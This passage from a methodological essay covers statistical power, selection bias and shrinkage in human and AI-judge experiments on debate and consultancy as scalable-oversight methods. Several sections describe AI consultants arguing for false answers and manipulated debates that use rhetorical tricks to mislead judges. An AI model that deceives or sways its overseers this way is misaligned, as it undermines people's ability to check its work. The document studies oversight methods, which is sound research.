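J is the number of judges and I is the number of items. More judges reduce the judge part and the remainder but leave the item part unchanged. The size of each part depends on the task. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between raters explained 15% of the variance, and differences between faces explained 26%. Another 33% came from particular raters liking particular faces.

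Psychologists have studied crossed designs for decades. Judd and colleagues say that many researchers wrongly assume these designs will always have adequate power if there are enough participants. In their example, the effect is half a standard deviation and the test uses eight items that account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, the signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed about 1.3, however many participants there are. In simulations based on real experiments, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) found that a test of how people name pictures had less than 60% power with 20 items, even with 96 participants.

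Items can be a source of random error even when researchers choose them deliberately. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) treats items as random if the researchers could have used others and want their conclusion to cover those as well, even if the items are not a true random sample. Oversight experiments meet this condition because researchers want conclusions that hold beyond, say, the 60 episodes they used. According to the same paper, if an analysis ignores differences between items, adding participants makes false positives more common, up to a rate of 100%. With enough judges, any accidental difference in difficulty between two sets of episodes becomes statistically significant.

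A mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation between judges and between items separately, avoids this. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), for example, uses this approach. Its 86 participants judged whether AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do were correct, and all of its models allowed for differences between participants and between statements. When a design is too complicated for a formula, researchers can simulate data with the expected correlations, run the planned test on each simulated dataset and count the significant results. *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests* (Wickelmaier, 2021) provides code for this.

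Experiments with AI judges have the same problem in a more extreme form. Thousands of verdicts from one model with one prompt resemble thousands of verdicts from one person. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allowed for the choice of judge model and prompt wording. In two applications, one of them on safety, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller. Collecting more data made the understatement worse, because the ordinary standard error kept shrinking while the error from the choice of model and prompt stayed the same.

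Studies disagree about whether a fixed budget should go to more items or more judges per item. For translation ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. Judd and colleagues' rule of thumb, which helps reconcile these findings, is to add to whichever group varies more or, if they vary about equally, to the smaller one. In an oversight experiment with tens of items and hundreds of verdicts, that will usually mean adding items, despite the cost of expert grading.

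### What lowers the error

Researchers can reduce the standard error without grading any more episodes by using **the same items in both arms**. One judge assesses each episode with the critique and a different judge assesses it without. A hard episode then lowers accuracy in both arms, and much of its effect cancels out of the gain. If d is the share of items on which one arm is right and the other wrong, g is the gain and n is the number of items, then

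standard error = √((d − g²)/n)

In the running case, if the two arms' verdicts on the same episode were unrelated, d would be 0.38 and the standard error 11.1 points, the same as with separate episodes. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, d falls to 0.27 and the standard error to 9.3 points. If d is 0.20, the standard error is 8.0 points, and a study with separate episodes would need about 58 per arm to match it. Using the same episodes in both arms also means that the experts grade 30 episodes instead of 60.

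In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card and colleagues showed that agreement between two classifiers strongly affects comparisons of their accuracy. In their example, a new model is two percentage points more accurate than an old one, and the two agree (both right or both wrong) on 90% of items. The new model alone is right on 6%, and the old one alone on 4%. With 500 test items, power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain 1.9-fold on average. With 2,000 items, power would be nearly 80% and the exaggeration only 1.1-fold. Power would also be adequate with 500 items if the models agreed on 97.5% of them.

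Items on which both arms are right, or both wrong, contribute nothing to the estimated gain, so the random error comes from items on which the arms disagree. For the same net gain, higher agreement means fewer disagreements and therefore less random error. Two people assessing a long episode will probably agree much less often than two similar classifiers, so this reduction in error is likely to be smaller in oversight experiments.

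A very small study is unreliable even when its verdicts are paired. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired verdicts, uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. With 30 episodes and a disagreement rate of d = 0.20, there will be about six such pairs. If all six favour the critique, the exact p-value is 0.03, but if only five do, it is 0.22.

Using **the same judges in both arms** removes differences in overall skill and strictness, because a lenient judge is lenient with and without the critique. Since a judge cannot assess the same episode twice, researchers can give half the judges episodes 1 to 15 with the critique and 16 to 30 without, and do the reverse for the other half. Judd and colleagues call this a counterbalanced design. The benefit itself still varies, since the critique will help some judges more than others and be more useful on some episodes. Judges may also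 learn from the critiques what to look for and then do better without them, and this carryover would shrink the measured gain.

**Graded confidence** keeps information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. A judge who gives the correct verdict a probability of 55% and one who gives it 95% both count as right, although the first was nearly guessing. In Miller's example, a model answers multiple-choice questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Scoring the probability it gives to the correct option, instead of a single sampled answer, cuts the variance by two thirds. The same reduction in the running case would lower the standard error from 11.1 to 6.4 points.

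Human judges are unlikely to do that well. Recchia and colleagues had participants give their initial confidence on a probability slider, but such ratings are noisy, unlike a model's probabilities. Judges who answer only 0% or 100% provide no more information than a binary verdict. Using probabilities also changes the measure from accuracy to the average probability given to the correct verdict. The gain may be smaller on that scale, and a lower standard error helps only if the gain shrinks proportionally less.

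With AI judges, researchers can average several verdicts on each item. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could never cut it by more than two thirds in that example, because resampling does not change which questions are in the test. Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature to make its answers less random. In one of his examples, this removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variation between questions, which resampling cannot reduce.

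### Rebuilding a standard error from a published result

Many papers report two percentages, the number of verdicts and a p-value, but no standard error. There are three ways to recover one.

If a paper gives the accuracy and number of items in each arm, the formula for independent proportions gives the standard error of the gain. If it gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain, the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92. The interval from −15.0 to +13.3 points that Carro and colleagues reported implies a standard error of about 7.2 points.

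A reader can calculate the standard error from a p-value because the test statistic, z, is normally the gain divided by its standard error. The reader converts the p-value to z, then divides the gain by z. For two-sided tests, z is 1.96 at p = 0.05, 2.17 at p = 0.03, 2.58 at p = 0.01 and 3.29 at p = 0.001. A gain of 20 points with p = 0.03 therefore implies a standard error of 20/2.17 ≈ 9.2 points. For a one-sided test, the reader first doubles the p-value. If a paper reports only "p < 0.05", the reader can calculate only an upper limit on the standard error, which is the gain divided by 1.96. The result is approximate if the p-value comes from a logistic regression or an exact test.

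Comparing the standard error from the p-value with the one from the formula can show how the researchers analysed their data. If the one from the p-value is clearly smaller, that suggests a paired analysis. If it is larger, that suggests they allowed for groups of similar verdicts. If the two match, they probably treated every verdict as independent.

Suppose a paper reports that a critique raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, with 150 verdicts per arm and p = 0.045. The p-value implies a standard error of 10/2.005 ≈ 5.0 points, which matches the formula for 150 independent verdicts per arm. But according to the methods section, each arm's verdicts cover only 30 episodes, with five judges per episode and different episodes in the two arms. If verdicts on the same episode were always identical, the standard error would be 11.1 points, so the correct value is between 5.0 and 11.1, or higher if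 individual judges assessed several episodes. If the correlation between verdicts on the same episode is 0.3, the standard error is 7.4 points and the p-value for the same ten-point gain is about 0.17.

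## Other ways results are selected, and how strongly selection acts in oversight research

Significance thresholds select large estimates, but so do other practices that involve no significance test. Readers often cannot see these practices in the finished paper.

### The best of five equally good protocols

Suppose a team tries five versions of debate, with different numbers of rounds and lengths of speech, and tests each on 50 leases. In truth the versions are equally good, and judges are right 70% of the time with every one. The standard error of each observed accuracy is

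√(0.70 × 0.30/50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The best version's expected score is therefore 1.16 × 6.5 ≈ 7.5 points above its true accuracy, or 77.5%. The team ran no test and may have reported all five scores honestly, but anyone who quotes the best score as that version's accuracy will overstate it.

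In about a third of such experiments, at least one version will score 80% or higher. The best and worst versions will differ by 15 points on average, which is enough to inspire a theory about why short speeches work. The bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of items:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, 50 items each (points) | Same, 200 items each (points) |
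|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 6.1 |

Using the same 50 leases for every version reduces the excess a little, because an easy set of leases then raises all the scores together. If verdicts on the same lease have a correlation of 0.3, the excess for five versions falls from 7.5 to 6.3 points.

Real protocols are rarely identical. If the true accuracies of the five versions had a standard deviation of five points, the winner would score about 9.5 points above the average version. Roughly 3.5 of those points would be a real advantage and 6 would be luck. The team should still choose the winner, but should expect its true accuracy to be lower than its score.

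The team can remove the bias by rerunning the winning version on leases that weren't used to choose it. The luck that raised its first score came from the original 50 leases and their judges, so if all five versions are equally good, its expected score on 50 new leases is 70%. The second score still has a standard error of 6.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The team must report it separately, because averaging the two scores would keep half the bias, about 3.8 points.

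Carro and colleagues wrote in their abstract that weighted voting gave the highest accuracy for human judges, so they were reporting the best of several results. Weighted voting combines several people's verdicts and gives more weight to confident ones. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The researchers computed these figures from verdicts in other arms and collected no separate data for voting. They corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, which limits false alarms but leaves the 65.3% unchanged. A new sample would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

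### Choices that leave less trace

With AI judges, a team can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in model, system prompt, question and other settings. The estimated effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction.

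The choice of prompt affects results in debate experiments too. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For one pairing of models, debate's advantage over the baseline, open consultancy, was 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. These are points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Elasky and colleagues reported both figures, but reporting only the first would have made debate's advantage look nearly twice as large as it was with the simpler prompt.

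Publishing the code does not solve this problem. Vaccaro points out that it lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but does not reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. Repeating the experiment may not provide a fresh test either, because a model judge with its randomness turned off should give much the same verdicts on the same items, including any that favored the result by chance.

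**Choosing a dataset** because pilots looked good there can mislead in two ways. If the final results include the pilot items, they also include any luck that made the dataset look good. If the team collects new items, the estimate is unbiased for that dataset but may overstate how much debate helps elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues chose their dataset for reasons that did not depend on debate's results. They wanted the hardest tasks with automatically checkable answers, and most alternatives were too easy or had unreliable answer keys.

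**Dropping participants** can change a gain. In the first lease study, debate judges got 35 of 50 leases right and consultancy judges got 30. Suppose the researchers later exclude three debate judges for not paying attention, and all three had answered wrong. Debate accuracy rises to 35 out of 47, and the gain grows from 10 to 14.5 percentage points. In a real study, Bowman and colleagues excluded people because of their scores.

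A rule that researchers fix in advance and apply to every arm is much safer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had one such rule, which would have excluded anyone who typed fewer than 20 characters per conversation on average, but no participant typed that little. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast.

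**Stopping when the result looks clear** raises the rate of false alarms. Suppose the lease researchers test after every ten leases per arm and stop as soon as p is below 0.05. If debate makes no difference, five such tests raise the chance of a significant result from 5% to about 14%. The earliest stops also exaggerate the effect most, because with ten leases per arm a gain must be at least about 40 points to be significant. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the results, such as running out of money, causes neither problem.

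**Stressing the subgroup with the largest effect** is another way of picking the best of several results. Liu and colleagues tested whether four rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and padding, swayed people who judged debates about detective stories. Together, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points to 11.1 for padding, and none was significant. Liu and colleagues rightly led with the combined figure, because the 11.1 is the highest of four noisy estimates.

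Their study also shows that selection can limit what an estimate applies to without distorting the estimate itself. Before recruiting anyone, they kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The human verdicts came later, so this screening did not select verdicts that were high or low by chance. But the 8.6-point estimate applies only to debates that the researchers chose for their power to mislead, all based on four stories.

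Researchers can also define subgroups by their results. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models and called the three in which debate helped "responders". With the main prompt, the average gain was 14.6 points among the responders and 9.0 across all five. They propose that debate works when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims, but acknowledge that with five pairings this is only a hypothesis. Similarly, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* highlighted that the benefits were largest for judges with mainstream beliefs.

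### Null results that became public

Researchers and journals do not hide every disappointing result. In debate research, some of the earliest experiments with people were failures, and the papers' titles report this.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, with a short argument and supporting quotations for each. Then 194 online workers chose between the answers. They had 90 seconds to look at what they were given, which was the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. Three workers judged each question.

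Workers were most accurate with quotations and no arguments. The paper divides the questions into three groups by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Across the groups, accuracy was 72% to 74% with quotations alone and 68% to 72% with both quotations and arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in all three groups, by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

The arguments condition beat the story alone by 1.0 to 5.2 points. A team determined to find a benefit could have presented that comparison as its main result. Parrish and colleagues also included the quotations-only condition and concluded that the quotations accounted for the gain.

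This null result is more informative than one from a small study could be. The public dataset has 2,944 arguments, enough for 1,472 questions. With three verdicts on each question in every condition, the standard error of the difference would be about one point if the verdicts were independent. The actual standard error is larger because the questions came from only 112 stories and the same people judged many of them. Even so, a ten-point benefit from these particular arguments is very unlikely.

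The researchers suspected that debate might need replies, so in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had professional writers add a counter-argument to each argument. They tested 32 judges in a pilot, kept the more accurate half and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Some of those 16 had probably been lucky in the pilot, but this could not favour either arm of the main experiment, because the same people judged with and without arguments.

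Judges could also abstain. When the payment scheme only mildly encouraged abstaining, they were correct 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with quotations alone. When it strongly encouraged abstaining, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. None of the differences between arguments and no arguments was significant. With 16 judges, this study was less able than the first to rule out a modest benefit. Some of the same researchers later took part in the study by Michael and colleagues, which found a benefit from longer, interactive debates.

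A third project never reached a main experiment. Researchers at New York University's Alignment Research Group wanted to know whether people who could not program could judge debates about code. Judges saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct output with help from either two AI debaters or one AI consultant that was randomly assigned an answer.

The group ran two pilots, each with five judges, only four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder ones and Claude 3 Opus. The models argued poorly for wrong answers to easy questions, and on hard questions they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. The group dropped the project in that form and published a postmortem.

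The researchers did not regard this as evidence against debate. Judges did so well with consultancy that the experiment could not test oversight of an expert capable of deceiving people, as the researchers had intended. The reasoning is sound, but stopping for this reason is also a form of selection. If teams go ahead only where consultancy fails in a pilot, the published experiments will come from settings where debate has the most room to improve on it. Ten consultancies are also too few to judge reliably whether a setting qualifies, since the standard error of an accuracy near 70% would be about 14 points.

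Newer papers report null results alongside positive ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found differences of +1.4 and −0.2 points. Carro and colleagues reported in their abstract that debate gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. In the body of the paper, they also reported that accuracy among people who later joined a group discussion rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

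### Signs that positive results travel further

A null result may still get less attention after it is made public. Parrish and colleagues presented their single-turn and two-turn studies at separate workshops, while the positive study by Khan and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. That study was also larger and used AI debaters, so the difference in attention may not be due to its positive result.

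Two talks by debate researchers show the same emphasis on positive results. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* highlighted debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy and said that the protocol "basically works", but also listed several doubts. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* began with positive findings, including the same experiment, and later mentioned Google DeepMind's failure to get positive results as a caveat. Both speakers mainly presented work by their own groups, so the talks are weak evidence about the field.

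Papers differ in whether they mention unfavorable earlier results. When Liu and colleagues introduce debate, they cite experiments in which it helped and none in which it failed. But Carro and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and start with the two null studies from 2022, and Elasky and colleagues call the findings uneven.

Better evidence comes from the wider study of how people work with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 estimates from 420 papers. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Less precise studies tended to find different effects from more precise ones, a pattern called funnel asymmetry. This can arise when small studies need large effects to get published, or when they use different tasks from large studies. A standard method for filling in missing studies found none to add.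 The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so it could not include null results that exist only as preprints.

An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found possible publication bias in comparisons between people with AI help and people alone, but not in comparisons with whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The researchers suggest that many authors and journals care mostly about whether AI improves on unaided people. If the same is true of oversight research, gains over unaided judging deserve more suspicion than gains over trusting the AI.

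Psychology is an example of how strong selection for positive results can be. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison between ordinary papers and registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Results were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but a gap that large is hard to explain without selection.

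The same paper cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning methods for equations that describe fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Researchers can therefore report success almost every time, without hiding any experiments, by choosing weak baselines. Critics of assigned consultancy have a similar worry.

Preregistration, a dated commitment to hypotheses and analyses before data collection, makes most of these choices visible. It appears to be rare in this area. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found only four papers on language processing that mentioned it, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for oversight experiments. Several recent studies were preregistered, though. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their work and disclosed where they departed from the plan. *Do People Trust AI Assistants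 Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* and Liu and colleagues also preregistered their hypotheses.

Studies with AI judges have begun to adopt the practice in looser forms. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) recorded its hypotheses and selection rules in the researchers' own version-control system, not an outside registry. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) covers a series of studies that an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up under one person's direction. Nearly all of them had a fixed outcome, budget and stopping rule before the first model call, but the reviewer was another AI model that was also one of the systems studied.

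A researcher can still explore privately and then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro therefore wants preregistrations to disclose how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. Disclosure would help readers judge the bias from picking the best of several versions, but would not remove it unless the registered experiment also used fresh items.

### What a leaky filter does to the exaggeration ratio

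The evidence suggests that the filter in debate research is leaky. Null results get out, but probably attract less notice than positive ones. A design calculation assumes a strict filter, and the difference matters a good deal. In the lease study with a true gain of five points and 50 items per arm, the exaggeration ratio was 4.3. Suppose that readers hear about every significant result, whatever its sign, and only some of the others:

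| Share of non-significant results that readers hear about | Average estimate they hear about (points) | Multiple of the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 18.7 | 3.7 |

The last row gives 3.7 rather than 4.3 because these averages include the estimates' minus signs, while the exaggeration ratio uses absolute values. Non-significant results are so common in small studies that reporting even a fifth of them removes most of the bias from the average. Dividing the average of a fully reported set of experiments by 4.3 therefore badly underestimates the true gain.

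However, publishing the null results does not make the significant estimates any smaller. In the lease study, they still average about 21 points in absolute size. The full exaggeration ratio therefore applies to a reader who starts from a single result because it was significant, as people often do with the best-known debate experiments, but not to one who averages every experiment, significant or not.

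## Which true effects are plausible, and how estimates are corrected towards them

The true gain to assume in a design calculation depends mostly on whether judges in one arm have evidence that judges in the other lack.

### New evidence or the same evidence

Suppose one group of judges in the lease study sees only the question and scores 50%. A second group also sees exact quotations of clauses 4 and 27, and a note that the flat is furnished. Most of them will answer correctly, so a true gain of 40 points is plausible. A third group sees the same quotations with two experts arguing about what they mean. The arguments may help or confuse some judges, but most would have been right without them. The true difference between the second and third groups is probably a few points, in either direction.

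Parrish and colleagues made the second kind of comparison when they added arguments to quotations, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

Comparisons of debate with consultancy often mix the two. If the judge cannot read the source text, a debate supplies quotations from both sides and a consultancy supplies them from only one. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the story, which suggests that part of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. The two kinds are also hard to separate. As Sudhir and colleagues point out, a stronger model gives the judge reasoning as well as facts, and nobody knows how to adjust for that.

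Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is honest. Judging from the published counts in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. It did each about half the time, so accuracy averaged 60%, ten points below debate. If people had responded in the same way to a consultant that was truthful 70% of the time, their accuracy would have matched that of debate. With a consultant that was truthful 85% of the time, it would have been about seven points higher than with debate.

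### Ceilings on the gain

Judges who start at 85% can gain at most 15 points, and usually much less, because a method that corrects some wrong verdicts will also spoil some right ones. Let a be the accuracy without the method, c the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects, and h the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

gain = (1 − a) × c − a × h

Among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 in the same study, debate corrected about 43% of initial verdicts that were wrong and reversed about 13% of those that were right. Their initial accuracy was 64%, so they gained seven percentage points. If the rates stayed the same, people who started at 50% would gain 15 points, and people who started at 85% would lose five. The rates would probably change with the difficulty of the questions, but the gain on hard questions is still a poor guide to the gain on easy ones.

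The expert's own accuracy also limits how large an effect is plausible. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, so the judge had little to gain by listening. Researchers can measure the gap between the critic's accuracy and the judge's before running any debates. This gap is only a rough ceiling on the effect, since a judge who knows when to trust the critic could outperform the critic.

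### What experiments on AI assistance suggest

The largest body of related evidence concerns people who work with AI help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 estimates from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual performance. On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

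Converting g to percentage points requires the standard deviation of the participants' scores. Suppose judges answer 20 questions each, with an average accuracy of 70%, and their true skill has a standard deviation of eight points. Luck over 20 questions raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 13 points, so a g of 0.64 is about eight points. If each judge gave only one verdict, every score would be 0% or 100%, and the same g would be about 29 points.

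Most oversight experiments use text. The average advantage over people alone was smaller for text (0.41, or about five points in the 20-question example) than for images (0.84).

True effects vary widely around these averages. The variances that Vaccaro and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.63 when people with AI help are compared with people alone, and 1.09 when they are compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI help makes people perform worse in about 16% of cases, and the combination beats both the person and the AI in about 42%.

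The effect of combining a person with an AI depends largely on which of them is better at the task. The combination scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better alone, and 0.46 above the person when the person was better. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Oversight research is mainly about tasks like the hotel reviews, where the AI is better than the person.

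The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one, but its average effects were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 estimates allowed the second comparison. The funnel plot was asymmetric because smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high.

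These averages are a reasonable starting point for comparing assisted with unaided judging, but they are less useful for comparing different ways of presenting the same help. The closest evidence compares experiments that included explanations of the AI's advice with experiments that didn't. In the 2024 analysis, the average gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, while in the 2026 analysis it was larger with explanations. In both analyses, the two groups of experiments may also have differed in other ways.

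### What experiments with AI judges suggest

Experiments with AI judges test debate directly and can use far more items. Their estimates of its effect still range from losses to gains of more than 30 points, partly because the studies compare different things. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had two AI judges argue with each other and compared their final verdicts with their first ones.

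| Study | Comparison | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Debate against open consultancy, five pairings, judge sees the whole task | −0.2 to +15.7 (macro-F1) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate against assigned consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | +2.4 |
| Carro and colleagues | After debate against before, five commercial models | −6.3 to +5.6 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate against assigned consultancy, Qwen2.5-7B as judge, only the experts have the sources | +19.0 |
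| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Final verdict against first verdict, two judges arguing | +0.5 to +31.7 |

The 31.7-point gain deserves little weight. It comes from pairing a very small model with a much stronger one, so the small model may simply have adopted the stronger one's answers. Pairs of similar models gained at most five points. The software also counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for option A and did not log how often this happened. According to the paper, these shifts should not be treated as clean estimates.

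Elasky's gains would be smaller if measured in accuracy instead of macro-F1, which is more sensitive to the rarer kind of answer. Suppose a judge assesses 75 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones. With consultancy, the judge accepts 72 correct solutions and 15 incorrect ones. With debate, it accepts the same 72 correct solutions but only 7 incorrect ones. Accuracy rises by 8 points, from 82% to 90%, but macro-F1 rises by 15 points.

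A poor baseline also explains part of one 14-point gain. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same experiments, that their main prompt urged judges to be sceptical. This made judges reject many more correct solutions without catching many more incorrect ones, which lowered the consultancy score. With a simpler prompt, the gain for this pairing fell to 7.3 points.

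The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested had no hidden text to learn about, and their average change in accuracy after a debate was almost exactly zero. The changes had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, partly because of random error. Three small open models became less accurate, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These results suggest that true accuracy gains of more than about ten points are unusual when both arms have the same evidence. Larger gains are plausible when debate also reveals hidden evidence, or when the baseline is assigned consultancy.

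### Whether AI judges are a fair guide to people

Carro and colleagues gave people and AI models debates from the same collection. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most models gained little or nothing. Part of this difference arose because the commercial models had less room to improve. They were already right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, perhaps because they knew much of the material from training. When the researchers instructed the same models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, their accuracy started at 50% to 54% and changed by −1.5 to +9.9 points. These starting points are closer to people's, but an instructed belief may not behave like a real one.

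The results for people and Claude Sonnet 4 are closer when debate is compared with consultancy. After the session, people were 8.9 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.4 points more accurate with debate. With about 100 people per arm, the human difference has a standard error of roughly seven points, so the two results are compatible.

Judges with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time after debates and GPT-4o 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of claims. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%. The paper compares the 67.9% with 50%, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Giving the models human personas did not make them imitate people much more faithfully, because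 they became more accurate than those people, at up to 78.5%.

AI judges also differ from each other in how they use a debate. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself. One small model checked in 82% of the consultancies but only 31% of the debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's objections instead. A stronger model checked nearly every time under both protocols. Human judges may vary as much, depending on their patience and expertise.

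Results from AI judges are useful for setting a rough range of plausible gains for human judges, but the range should be wider than those results alone suggest.

### The shrinkage formula

Shrinkage combines a study's estimate with a **prior**, a description of how plausible different true gains were before the study. The simplest prior is a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation τ, called its spread. If the study's estimate is b and its standard error is s, then

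corrected gain = m + (b − m) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose a study finds that debate adds 10 points, with a standard error of 5 points. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, we multiply the estimate by 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5, and the corrected gain is 5 points. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 points, we multiply by 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and the corrected gain is 8 points.

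The first result can be illustrated with thousands of methods whose true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, each tested in a study with a standard error of 5. Real differences and luck then contribute equally to the variation in the estimates, so the methods that appear to add 10 points have an average true gain of 5. The average is still 5 if journals publish only significant results, because these studies all have the same estimate and standard error and are therefore equally likely to be published. But the prior has to describe all the methods that researchers test, including those whose results they never publish.

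A spread of 5 points puts about 95% of true gains between −10 and +10. This seems reasonable when both arms have the same evidence. A spread of 10 suits comparisons of debate with assigned consultancy when the text is hidden, because larger gains are plausible there.

The correction also makes it less certain that debate helps. The raw estimate has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 19.8 points, which just excludes zero. The corrected interval runs from −1.9 to 11.9 with the narrower prior and from −0.8 to 16.8 with the wider one, so both include zero. The probability that debate helps is 92% with the narrower prior and 96% with the wider one.

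The plausible effects need not be centred on zero. Researchers designed debate to help, and someone who expects a gain of about 4 points, with a spread of 5, would correct the 10-point estimate to 7. If judges receive decisive quotations in one arm and nothing in the other, a centre of 20 and a spread of 10 might be sensible. The corrected gain would then be 12 points, which is higher than the raw estimate.

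Understated standard errors make the correction too small. If the true standard error is 7.5 points rather than 5 because the verdicts are grouped, the corrected gains under the two zero-centred priors fall from 5 and 8 points to 3.1 and 6.4.

### Borrowing a prior from medicine

Researchers can estimate a prior from past experiments instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* describes how companies do this with their own online experiments, using a prior in which some changes have no effect and the effects of the rest follow a bell curve. It recommends at least 200 past results from the same programme, and warns that more data will not help if the results come only from successful experiments or from very different programmes. Oversight research has far fewer than 200 comparable experiments, and its best-known results may be partly selected for success.

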